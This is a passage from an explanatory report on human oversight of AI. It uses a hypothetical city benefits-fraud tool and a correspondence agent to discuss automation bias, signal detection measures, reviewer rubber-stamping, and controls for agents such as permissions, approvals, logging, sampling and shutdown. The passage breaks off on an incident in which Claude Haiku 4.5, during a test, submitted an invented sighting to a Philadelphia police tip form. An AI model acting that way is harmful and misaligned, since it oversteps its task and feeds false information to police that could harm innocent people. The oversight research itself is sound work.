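The order in which officers see information also matters. A high risk score can make people pay more attention to evidence that fits it, so Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers might form their own view of a case before they see the output. This is difficult when officers receive only files that the tool flagged. The city could mix in the 900 unflagged files that it already needs to check to estimate missed fraud. Officers would then review 2,900 files, of which about 610 (21%) are fraudulent, without knowing which ones the tool had flagged. This works only if a flag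 does not stop the payment, since a stopped payment would show officers that the file was flagged.

### Work design and interfaces

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops with four groups of three people from computer science and psychology. Participants had 20 minutes to check whether an AI system had graded 82 test answers correctly, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test but found this ineffective and frustrating. Some were unsure whether their job was to grade the tests or to oversee the grading.

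The participants then designed their own screens on paper. Some removed the button for accepting each grade because it encouraged them to grade everything again. Others put students just below the pass mark in a separate area, since a grading mistake could make them fail. Faas and colleagues combined these ideas with a psychological model of good work to produce twelve design considerations. These include variety, feedback on the effect of interventions, some freedom over methods and timing, a manageable workload, and a clear division between the overseer's tasks and the AI's.

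The city could put households whose rent is due soonest at the top of the list, much as the participants did with borderline students. But it should keep a button for confirming each flag, because a stop would need an officer's express approval. The workshops had only twelve participants and used paper prototypes, so they are a source of design ideas but do not show that the new screens would help anyone catch more errors.

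Oversight also involves people who never open an individual file. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity, so an organisation has to assign people to it and train them. The paper distinguishes three layers. In real-time oversight, people correct single outputs. In systemic oversight, they look at results over many cases and may retrain the model or redesign the work. In compliance oversight, they enforce laws and contracts. An officer who keeps finding misread payslips can clear the flags, but needs a way to pass the problem to someone who can repair the tool.

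Gaube and colleagues also provide a template for documenting each layer. It covers the oversight task, the technology, the personnel and the organisation, followed by how overseers monitor the system, assess risk, decide and intervene. The researchers completed the template themselves for examples in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, writing down the roles revealed that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The researchers did not measure whether the template reduced harm.

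### A specification for the fraud tool

Using these ideas, the city could write the following specification.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Outputs under oversight | Every flag, and the monthly pattern of flags by district and group |
| Effect of a flag | None until an officer confirms the suspicion; if nobody decides in time, payment continues |
| Case reviewers | Two benefits officers with no targets for stopping fraud |
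| Authority | Either officer can clear a flag alone, and no manager can penalise an officer for the number cleared |
| Information | The full application first, then the score, the reasons for it and the tool's known weaknesses |
| Skill | Knowledge of the benefit rules, and a passed test on 50 files that include the tool's typical mistakes |
| Time | 30 minutes per file on average, with a decision within five working days |
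| When to act | Clear the flag unless the file contains specific evidence of fraud; call the applicant before confirming it |
| Pattern reviewer | An analyst outside the housing office, who reports every month |
| Off switch | The analyst or the head of benefits can suspend the tool, and must do so if wrong flags exceed 10% in any group of 500 or more applicants |
| Backup | Officers choose files by hand, and payments continue |
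| Return to service | After an investigation and a new test, with approval from a director who does not manage the savings |
| Tests of the oversight | Before launch, once a year, and after any major change to the tool, the staff or the time per file |

Because the rate for newcomers is already 14%, the off switch would require the city to improve the tool before launch or exclude newcomers from it.

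#### The hours behind the promise

The time specified for reviewing each flag determines much of the staffing cost. At 30 minutes each, reviewing 2,000 flags a year takes 1,000 hours, or two-thirds of a post if a full-time officer has 1,500 hours a year for casework. At five minutes each, it takes about 167 hours, or about a ninth of a post. The city's impact assessment could describe either arrangement as "an officer reviews every flag".

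In five minutes, an officer can open the file and compare one payslip with the income on the form, but probably can't call the applicant or find out why two figures differ. The shorter review saves 833 hours a year. At €40 an hour, that is about €33,000, or €24 for each of the 1,400 honest applicants whose files would get a more superficial check.

The current six-week wait is due more to the queue than to the length of a review. About 38 flags arrive each week, so a steady six-week wait means roughly 230 files are waiting at any time. To cut the wait to one week, officers would have to clear about 192 of them, which would take 96 hours at 30 minutes each. The city would pay for this extra work once, but officers would then need enough spare time to keep the queue from growing again during holidays and busy months.

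The table below includes the work of reviewing the flags as well as the checks and appeals from the earlier calculations. It assumes that an appeal takes an hour.

| Task | Cases a year | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of flags | 2,000 | 30 | 1,000 |
| Sample of unflagged files | 900 | 30 | 450 |
| Appeals | 170 | 60 | 170 |
| Independent second look at flags without an appeal | 183 | 30 | 92 |
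| Total | | | 1,712 |

Appeals should fall once a flag no longer stops a payment, but the total would still be well above 1,000 hours. If the city pays for only 1,000 hours and expects officers to do everything in the table, the average review would have to shrink to about 17 minutes. The specification would then be inaccurate from the first day.

### The moral crumple zone

Naming an overseer can also give an organisation someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the nearest operator may take the moral and legal blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. NIST lists Elish's work among its references for both Govern 3.2 and Map 3.5.

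Suppose a director cuts the review time to five minutes, and an officer confirms a flag on an honest family, which then loses its home. An investigator who starts with the file will find the officer first, because the officer's name is on the decision. The director's instruction may be in an old email about budgets, and the developer's choice of training data may not be in the city's records.

People's own sense of responsibility also depends on how much choice they have. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people watched videos from a delivery drone and responded to ten critical situations. The screen always showed six actions, but a simulated AI system limited some participants to four, two or one of them. In the last situation, every action led to a crash. Participants who could select only one action felt less responsible than the other groups, which did not differ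 significantly from one another. The number of options did not significantly affect how responsible participants held the developer.

Decisions were also more accurate with a single option, but accuracy did not differ significantly among the other groups. The arrangement that improved safety therefore left people with no real choice. The experiment measured how responsible people without drone expertise felt in a simulation, not how much blame they deserved. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to add pseudo-choices, which would make an overseer look responsible without offering a way to prevent the harm.

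Specifying an officer's authority partly answers Elish's objection, because an investigator can then compare the officer's duties with the officer's powers. An officer who had 30 minutes, the full file and the power to clear the flag, but confirmed it without looking, deserves some of the blame. If the officer had only five minutes, whoever set that limit deserves more of the blame. The specification should therefore name both the people who review the files and the people who choose the review time, the staffing and the tool's threshold. On Sterz and colleagues' account, an overseer and a deployer can both be responsible for the same risk.

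A written specification is only a partial answer because the organisation writes it. A city could give its officers broad authority on paper but too little time to use it, and the document would then make it easier to blame them. Managers can also discourage overrides without forbidding them, for instance by questioning every cleared flag at a staff meeting. An auditor could test whether the authority is real by looking at how often officers clear flags, what happens to those who clear the most, and whether anyone has ever used the off switch. If nobody has, the city could hold a yearly drill in which the analyst suspends the tool for a day without asking permission.

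## How often human reviewers catch AI errors

The city's specification gives each officer the time and authority to clear a wrong flag, but the city can learn whether officers actually do so only by counting their mistakes. It can count them using signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study people who look for something that is easy to miss, such as a faint blip on a radar screen. The city's officers are looking for wrong flags.

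### Hits and false alarms

The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers override. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of correct outputs they override. Suppose the officers review all 2,000 flags, and specialists later establish which applicants were honest.

| Flag | Officer clears it | Officer confirms it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong (honest applicant) | 840 | 560 | 1,400 |
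| Right (fraudulent applicant) | 60 | 540 | 600 |
| Total | 900 | 1,100 | 2,000 |

The hit rate is 840 / 1,400 = 0.6 and the false-alarm rate is 60 / 600 = 0.1. Under the new specification, the city stops a payment only when an officer confirms the flag. It stops payments to 1,100 people, and 560 of them, just over half, are honest, even though an officer has reviewed every case.

A manager who checked only the overrides could easily miss this. Officers cleared 900 flags, 840 (93%) of them correctly, so their judgment would look excellent. The 560 mistakes are among the flags they confirmed.

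Neither rate is enough by itself, since an officer who cleared every flag would have a perfect hit rate and stop no fraud. Signal detection theory combines the two rates into a measure of ability, called sensitivity (d′), and a measure of leaning, called the criterion (c):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Here z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so z(0.5) = 0, z(0.6) ≈ 0.25 and z(0.1) ≈ −1.28. For the city's officers, d′ is about 1.53 and c is about 0.51. A d′ of zero would mean they overrode right and wrong flags equally often, and so could not tell them apart. A positive c means they lean towards accepting the tool's output.

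The distinction helps in choosing a remedy. Better information or training can raise d′, while an instruction to be more lenient mostly changes c, which prevents some mistakes but causes others. The table shows what would happen if the officers' sensitivity (d′) stayed at 1.53 and only their leaning (c) changed. It relies on the theory's usual assumption that the evidence for right and wrong flags follows two bell curves of equal width, which real cases will fit only roughly.

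| Leaning | c | H | F | Honest applicants stopped | Frauds released | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the tool (current) | 0.51 | 60% | 10% | 560 | 60 | 620 |
| Neutral | 0 | 78% | 22% | 310 | 133 | 443 |
| Fewest mistakes | −0.55 | 91% | 41% | 131 | 249 | 380 |
| Enough to catch 95% of wrong flags | −0.88 | 95% | 54% | 70 | 326 | 396 |

Seven in ten flags are wrong, so officers who lean towards accepting them make far more mistakes than they need to. But if they were lenient enough to catch 95% of the wrong flags, they would release frauds worth €978,000 a year, at €3,000 per fraud, compared with €180,000 now. To catch 95% while still releasing only 60 frauds a year, they would need a d′ of about 2.9, nearly twice their current level.

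If the impact assessment had assumed that officers would catch 95% of wrong flags, it would have listed 70 payments a year as still wrongly stopped after review, an eighth of the true number. At the earlier rate of one lost home for every 20 wrongly delayed households, it would have predicted three or four lost homes, when the city should expect 28. Reviewing flags also does nothing about the 200 frauds that the tool misses, because reviewers never see those files.

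### Doctors who give up the right answer

Much of the recent evidence on how often reviewers catch AI errors comes from medicine, because researchers can give doctors cases with known answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer and the medical sources it cited. They judged whether those sources supported the answer of the system, called CORA, and could then change their own.

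The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, so the AI helped on average. But when a physician had the right answer and CORA had a wrong one, the physician kept the right answer in only 31 of 48 decisions (65%). Physicians did so in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no source supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one source did.

The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random. A physician who was already inclined to switch may have judged the sources more favorably. Still, the gap is very wide and suggests a risk for the city. If the tool misreads a payslip and shows the officer that payslip as evidence, the flag may look better supported than one with no evidence.

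Published rates of automation bias can look much lower when researchers divide by all decisions instead of only those in which the mistake was possible. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with AI predictions. AI improved their estimates overall, but in about 7% of cases wrong advice overturned a correct judgement, in line with the 6% to 11% that an earlier review found in other medical fields. By a similar calculation, the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study gave in to wrong advice in 17 of 736 decisions, or 2.3%, but they could have made that mistake in only 48 decisions, which makes the rate 35%. The city could likewise describe its 560 errors as 2.8% of all applications or 40% of wrong flags, but only the second figure measures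 how well its officers catch errors.

Doctors have done much worse when researchers first tried to win their trust. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly. The researchers invented the suggestions, so the experiment measures how people respond to advice they think comes from AI. A real product's errors might be easier or harder to spot.

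### Which errors people notice

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 people in the United States checked ten figures. The researchers told them that an AI system had extracted the figures from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions, but had written the figures themselves, so they knew where the errors were. They measured performance on the last seven figures, four of which were wrong.

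| Error in the suggestion | Share of participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| Misspelt number, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| Real number from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| Number that broke the reporting rules | 31% |

Participants could find the first two kinds of error by comparing the suggestion with the table. To find the last kind, they had to understand the rules, which were printed at the bottom of every screen. Only 21% of participants accepted one correct suggestion that depended on a technical distinction between two ways of counting emissions. So a single hit rate can hide a large difference in how often reviewers catch easy and difficult errors. The city's officers might catch most misread payslips and still miss most cases where the tool misapplied a rule on irregular income.

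The researchers also varied how much work a correction took. Half of the participants had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. The first group rejected fewer suggestions and missed more errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on general-purpose AI by more than 100 experts, highlights this result. But the first group also rejected fewer correct suggestions, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. Once the researchers controlled for other factors, accuracy did not differ. The extra work seems to have changed how readily people rejected suggestions more than how well they could tell correct ones from incorrect ones.

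This fits Sterz and colleagues' warning that requiring a report after every override discourages overrides. In the city, the harm would fall on honest households even if the total number of mistakes stayed the same.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographics. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate, but they also rejected more correct suggestions. The participants were online workers with no special knowledge of emissions, so the percentages may not apply to trained officers.

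### When reviewers add their own bias

An overseer can override AI often and still fail to correct it. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a game of trust for money, and the professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had done.

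One group of professionals decided without a model. Another received recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. A third received recommendations from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not protect applicants. Professionals followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women. Those who used the fair model favoured neither sex, while those who used the discriminatory model favoured men and also discriminated against Italians.

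The professionals also often overrode the model. Even when it gave one applicant a clearly higher grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. Most of the professionals would have earned more by following either model every time. The recommendations still changed whom they discriminated against, and their many overrides did not remove the model's bias.

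For the city, a high override rate is therefore weak evidence of good oversight. The city should also compare hit rates between groups, because its officers' overall hit rate of 60% could combine 50% for newcomers with 70% for everyone else.

| Group | Applicants | Wrong flags | Wrong flags cleared | Payments wrongly stopped | Share of group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 5,000 | 700 | 350 | 350 | 7% |
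| Everyone else | 15,000 | 700 | 490 | 210 | 1.4% |

Human review reduces the number of errors in both groups, but it turns a threefold difference in wrong flags into a fivefold difference in wrongly stopped payments.

### Whether a reviewer improves on AI alone

In early experiments, Green and Chen (2019) asked members of the public to make predictions with an algorithm's help, for example about defendants awaiting trial. Green (2021) recounts in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that the advice could improve predictions, but people were usually wrong about when to depart from it. They also showed racial bias in how they used it.

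*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but somewhat worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to gain when people were better than the AI at the task, and to lose when the AI was better.

Trials since then mostly fit this pattern. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues found that doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they used it for a first or a second opinion, but did not reliably outperform the AI alone. Similarly, Chanda and colleagues' figures imply that CORA was right about 88% of the time on the 192 questions for which three physicians rated the sources, somewhat more often than the physicians who had its help. *From model failure to system harm* cites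 a 2026 meta-analysis of people working with large language models, which found possible benefits for some tasks and a lot of uncertainty.

A hospital deciding whether to give its doctors AI should compare doctors with and without it, while an organisation that relies on people to correct AI should compare the AI with and without those people. These two comparisons are easy to confuse. Chanda and colleagues found an improvement of nearly 12 percentage points when doctors used AI, which supports giving it to doctors but does not show that doctors make the AI safer.

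The city's officers improve on their tool because it is wrong so often. Their review reduces the mistakes among the tool's 2,000 flags from 1,400 to 620. This benefit would disappear if the tool became accurate enough. If the developer cut the wrong flags to 50, and the 600 right flags and the officers' hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, the officers would correct 30 wrong flags but release 60 frauds, raising the total from 50 mistakes to 80. Review breaks even at 100 wrong flags. Below that, it is worthwhile only if wrongly stopping an honest household's rent money is worse than paying a fraudulent claim, which it may well be.

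People have also caught serious errors in practice. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses an algorithm to help staff decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that when a technical fault produced wrong scores, staff were less likely to follow those scores than correct ones. The staff could judge a case without the score because they had the caller's account and the family's records, which a reviewer who sees only the AI's output would lack.

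### Green's case against oversight policies

Green collected 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms, and argued that these policies expect people to do things that research suggests people cannot do reliably. Green also argued that because the policies seem to solve the problem of faulty or unjust tools, governments can use such tools with less scrutiny.

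The policies take three approaches, and Green objects to each.

| Approach | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions by machine alone | The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation | An official who approves everything is enough to avoid the restriction |
| Rely on human discretion | The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk score in sentencing if they could overrule it | People often overrule good advice and follow bad advice |
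| Require "meaningful" review | Washington State's law on facial recognition | No policy defines the term, and explanations and training have not reliably helped |

Green points out that governments adopt an algorithm because they expect it to predict better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes. Green also argues that judging a prediction can be harder than making one. Court records suggest that discretion can do harm as well. In several US jurisdictions, judges have often overridden recommendations to release defendants, and have treated Black defendants more severely than white defendants with the same risk score.

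After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and the technology companies blamed the system's users. But the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green also argues that the chief and the companies, who had chosen to use and sell such a system, were more responsible than the detective.

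As a remedy, Green proposes "institutional oversight" in two stages. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without democratic approval. The more a decision needs individual judgement and the less trustworthy the algorithm, the stronger the case for leaving the decision to people. An agency would find it hard to justify a fraud tool that is wrong about seven in ten of the people it flags.

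Critics can reply that Green sets the standard too high, because oversight can be useful without being reliable. The city's mediocre officers, for example, still spare 840 honest households. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three goals for overseers: taking over when AI fails, detecting its errors, and achieving better results together than either could alone. The third goal is the most demanding, and experiments on it have had the most disappointing results. A city that only wants fewer wrongly stopped payments can succeed without meeting it. Green's definition of human oversight also covers only the judgement of a single output, so his evidence has little bearing on systemic oversight, such as the analyst's monthly count of flags by group.

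Another reply is that governments should test human oversight in each setting, because people's performance varies so much between settings. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* gives examples of success, such as drivers who took control of autonomous cars in danger, but also describes an experiment in which people failed to learn over several rounds to disregard poor recommendations. Before the EU adopted its AI Act, ZEW (2023), a German economic research institute, recommended such tests and advised against relying on oversight that fails them. This partly agrees with Green, who also wants evidence before an agency adopts a tool.

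Those replies answer the claim that people cannot oversee AI fairly well, but the claim about legitimacy less well. Even if reviewers made no mistakes, the city's elected councillors would still have to decide whether the city should stop people's rent money on the basis of a score, and the reviewers' success would make that choice harder to challenge. To decide, the councillors need to know that the expected residual error is 560, not 70.

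### Approval in 1.2 seconds

Human reviewers can approve a system's decisions with very little scrutiny. In March 2023, ProPublica reported that the US health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to compare each patient's diagnosis with the tests and treatments the company considered acceptable for it. When they did not match, a company doctor signed the denial, often in a batch and without opening the patient's file. According to ProPublica, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

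Cigna disputed the report, describing PxDx as a simple tool for sorting claims and not AI. It also pointed out that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody went without care because of them. Patients could still receive the bill, though.

In July 2023, patients filed a class action against Cigna in a federal court in California, arguing that it had not given their claims the individual medical review it owed them. In March 2025 the judge dismissed part of the case and let part continue. A California law in force since January 2025 requires a doctor or other qualified health professional to decide whether care is medically necessary, and prohibits insurers from leaving that decision to AI alone. However, a doctor who signs a denial without reading the claim could still appear to comply unless regulators check how the review is done.

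The city's officers could approve a whole year's 2,000 flags in 40 minutes if they spent 1.2 seconds on each. A log of how long each file was open would reveal such quick approvals, but it would be much less useful for telling a good review from a mediocre one. Participants in Beck and colleagues' study spent about 55 seconds on a suggestion whether they judged it correctly or not.

### Which remedies help

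Organisations often respond to automation bias by adding explanations, but the results are poor. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and explanations given as highlighted images did not significantly protect the clinicians. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations, and that people defer to AI more when its output is hard to check. This suggests giving officers something they can verify quickly. A link to the payslip beside the income on the form is probably more useful than a list of the factors behind a score, although Chanda and colleagues' experience with citations shows that people can misjudge evidence too.

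It is uncertain how much extra time helps reviewers catch errors. Rosbach and colleagues had experts assess half of the images under time pressure. The experts did not follow wrong advice more often under pressure, but their errors were larger when they did. In Beck and colleagues' statistical model, people who took longer missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct suggestions. Participants in that study chose their own pace, so careful people may simply have worked more slowly. A 30-minute review gives the city's officers time to phone an applicant, which none of these participants could do, and being able to call may matter more than the extra time itself.

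Research on older kinds of automation gives some support for accountability, and Bengio and colleagues list it as a possible remedy. Financial rewards seem to be a weak substitute. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%, which made no meaningful difference. The bonus was small and most people could not win it, so a larger one might work better. Rewards also will not help an officer who lacks the information to recognise an error.

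Asking people to decide before they see the AI's output is more promising. Green, who is sceptical of most design remedies, cites two experiments in which this kind of prompt improved decisions. But the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study all recorded their own answer first, and they still gave up the right answer in about a third of the cases where CORA was wrong. The study had no group that saw CORA's answer first, so it cannot show whether answering first helped.

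Overseers also need to find out when they are wrong. An officer who confirms a wrong flag may never learn of the mistake unless the applicant appeals. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment complained that they had no feedback on their decisions or the model's. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases.

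Planted errors can supply that feedback. Bengio and colleagues mention "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests whether its staff rely on AI too much, but they cite no evidence that the drills reduce mistakes. It is easier to show that the drills can measure how often staff catch errors. Each year, the city could add 50 flagged files from invented honest applicants to the officers' normal work, which would take 25 hours at 30 minutes per file. Officers with a hit rate of 95% would clear 47 or 48 of them. If they cleared 30, the city could be confident that the true rate was between about 46% and 74%, and would have to correct its impact assessment.

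The planted files must contain the kinds of mistakes the tool makes. If the city planted only confused digits, which 82% of Beck and colleagues' participants caught, it would probably overestimate how often its officers notice a misapplied rule.

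## Oversight of AI agents that act in many steps

Overseers of an AI agent have far more to watch than an officer reviewing a flag from the fraud tool, who judges a single output. An agent plans and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, such as searching records, changing a database and sending emails, and it decides at least some of the steps itself. Suppose the city's housing office adds an agent for routine correspondence that reads applicants' letters, updates their records, recalculates their benefit and replies to them. It takes about 400 actions a day, across 20 tasks of about 20 actions each.

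Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority has published guidance specifically on AI agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which builds on the general framework of 2020. The current version came out in May 2026, after comments from more than 60 companies. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, organisations do not have to follow the framework but remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

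### How mistakes spread

Small error rates add up over many steps. If an agent gets 99% of its actions right and its errors are independent, it completes a 20-action task without a mistake 82% of the time (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). If it does 20 such tasks a day, an average of between three and four will contain at least one error.

Real errors are often not independent, because later actions build on earlier ones. Suppose the agent reads a monthly wage of €1,600 as a weekly one. It enters the wrong income, recalculates the benefit as zero, closes the claim, and emails the applicant and the landlord. Each later action follows from the misread wage, so an officer who checked the closure or the emails against the applicant's record would find them correct for the income shown there. IMDA describes the same effect in a supply chain, where one invented stock figure can result in later orders that are far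 too large or too small.

The city can correct the income and reopen the claim, but it cannot unsend the emails. Reversibility is one of the factors IMDA uses to judge how much harm an agent could do. Others include the agent's access to sensitive data and outside systems, and whether it can change data or only read it. The OCC's framework for banks uses similar factors.

Agents can also affect people whom nobody considered. The city could list the people affected by the fraud tool because the tool produces one kind of output about one group. An agent with an email account can write to anyone. If it asks an applicant's employer to confirm a wage, the employer learns that the applicant has claimed housing benefit. The city's assessment probably does not mention employers. For an agent, it makes sense to start the list of affected people from the agent's permissions, by checking whom it could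 contact and whose data it could change with each tool.

### Limits on permitted actions

The most reliable way to prevent a harmful action is to make it impossible. IMDA recommends giving an agent only the tools and data it needs for its task, having it follow a set procedure where one exists, and running risky work in a closed environment. It prefers fixed technical limits to written instructions. The city's agent may misapply or lose track of an instruction not to contact employers, but it cannot email them if the email system accepts only the addresses of applicants and landlords on file.

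IMDA also advises against letting employees give an agent more access than they have themselves. Each agent should have its own identity, tied to a person or department, so that the city can tell from its records which agent changed a file and who is responsible for that agent.

One of IMDA's case studies describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets which employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer in total. Special hardware blocks anything outside those limits. Limits reduce the ways an agent can go wrong, but someone still has to check what it does within them. For example, a cap on the total would stop a wildly inflated payroll, but it would not by itself stop two employees from receiving each other's salaries.

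### Approval before selected actions

An organisation can choose between a human in the loop and a human on the loop for each kind of action an agent takes. IMDA suggests requiring human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible ones such as payments and messages, behaviour unusual for the agent, and anything else users choose.

If the city spent 30 seconds approving each of 400 actions a day, approvals would take 3 hours 20 minutes a day, or 833 hours over 250 working days. That is more than half of a full-time officer's 1,500 hours of casework. Thirty seconds is also too short to compare a payslip with a record, and IMDA warns that constant requests for approval can cause alert fatigue and automation bias.

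Suppose 5% of the actions, or 20 a day, cannot be undone. An officer who approves only those can spend five minutes on each and finish in 1 hour 40 minutes. But this works only if the software correctly identifies which actions cannot be undone.

| Approval rule | Actions to approve | Time for each | Time a day | Irreversible actions without approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 400 | 30 seconds | 3 h 20 min | 0 |
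| Irreversible actions, with perfect sorting | 20 | 5 minutes | 1 h 40 min | 0 |
| Cautious sorting, which also holds back 5% of the other 380 | 39 | 5 minutes | 3 h 15 min | 0 |
| Loose sorting, which misses 2 of the 20 | 18 | 5 minutes | 1 h 30 min | 2 |

Cautious sorting uses up almost all the time saved. Loose sorting is worse for applicants because it lets through 500 irreversible actions a year, but a manager who looked only at staff time would think it the best of the four.

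Sorting tasks by how much oversight they need also takes judgement. Dayos, an automation company in IMDA's case studies, scores its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether human review is feasible. An agent handles 60% of them without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix and an engineer decides. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos lets the agent handle access requests alone because it considers them fully reversible. An administrator can withdraw someone's access to a file, but that person may already have read it. The case study reports a saving of $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rates, so it illustrates sorting well but doesn't show that Dayos sorts requests correctly.

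One approval can also cover many actions. In Tencent's coding assistant, permission to edit files lasts for a session, while permission to run a command can be permanent for a project. The assistant asks for approval again if a later command looks suspicious. Users click much less this way, but they approve a kind of action without seeing every instance of it.

To keep approval from becoming a formality, IMDA recommends short requests that state the risk, and regular audits of how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. IMDA notes that a low override rate may indicate rubber-stamping; it may also indicate a good agent. If 2% of the city's 5,000 irreversible actions a year are wrong, a perfect reviewer rejects those 100. A reviewer who rejects 2% at random has the same override rate but catches about two of the wrong actions. To tell these reviewers apart,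 the city would need to plant errors, as it did with the fraud tool.

### Pausing on uncertainty

IMDA also suggests prompting an agent to summarise its understanding of a task and request clarification before it proceeds. This should help when an applicant's letter is ambiguous, but it would do little to prevent the misread wage if the agent detected no ambiguity. IMDA also cautions that the reasoning an agent writes out may not accurately explain its actions.

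The city can add triggers that do not depend on the agent's confidence. For example, the software could pause a task whenever an applicant's recorded income more than doubles. That would catch the misread wage before the agent closed the claim, but it would also cause some needless pauses for people who have found a better job.

IMDA also recommends refusing an action by default when no supervisor is available or no approval rule covers it. This is sensible for most actions. For example, it protects a household when the agent proposes to stop a payment. But when the agent proposes to restart one, refusal leaves the household without money for the rent. The city should therefore choose a default for each kind of action.

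### Logs and sampled review

Nobody can approve an action that the software has classed as harmless, so the city needs another way to find mistakes among the remaining 380. IMDA recommends logging each step, giving priority to risky activities such as payments and database changes, and preventing anyone from deleting records of failures. Since people cannot read all the logs in real time, IMDA also suggests automatic alerts, for instance when an agent tries to open data it is not authorised to see. Other agents can also watch for anomalies. Low-priority alerts can wait for a scheduled review.

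The city should sample whole tasks for review rather than scattered actions, because an officer would notice the misread wage only by seeing the payslip and the record together. At two minutes per action, an officer would need 40 minutes to read one of the day's 20 tasks from start to finish.

Suppose an officer reviews a random 5% of an agent's tasks. If a fault affects one task a day, and the officer always recognises it in the tasks reviewed, there is still a 49% chance that it remains undiscovered after 14 working days (0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49). A mistake that happens only once has a 95% chance of never being reviewed. Sampling can therefore give a reasonable estimate of how often an agent goes wrong, but it is unlikely to catch a rare and serious action in time for anyone to respond.

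### Stopping an agent

IMDA recommends deciding in advance how to respond to each type of alert. A serious alert might halt the agent until a person has reviewed it, and a catastrophic failure might require shutting the agent down and switching to a backup.

Speed matters more here than with the fraud tool. At 400 actions in an eight-hour day, the agent acts every 72 seconds, so an officer who takes ten minutes to respond to an alert allows about eight more actions. Stopping the agent immediately can also cause problems by leaving tasks half-finished. If the agent has closed an old claim but not yet opened the new one, the applicant has no claim. Someone has to use the log to find such tasks and complete or undo them.

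The city also needs staff who can take over from the agent. IMDA warns that staff may lose basic operational knowledge as agents do more of the simple tasks that newcomers usually learn from. A yearly shutdown drill, like the one for the fraud tool, would also test whether staff can still do the work by hand.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

An organisation can log a harmful action but discover it late, as an incident at the AI company Anthropic shows. On 18 July 2026, during a test, the company's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page concerned an unsolved homicide and contained a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. The model submitted an invented sighting of someone who matched "the description", although the site did not describe a culprit.

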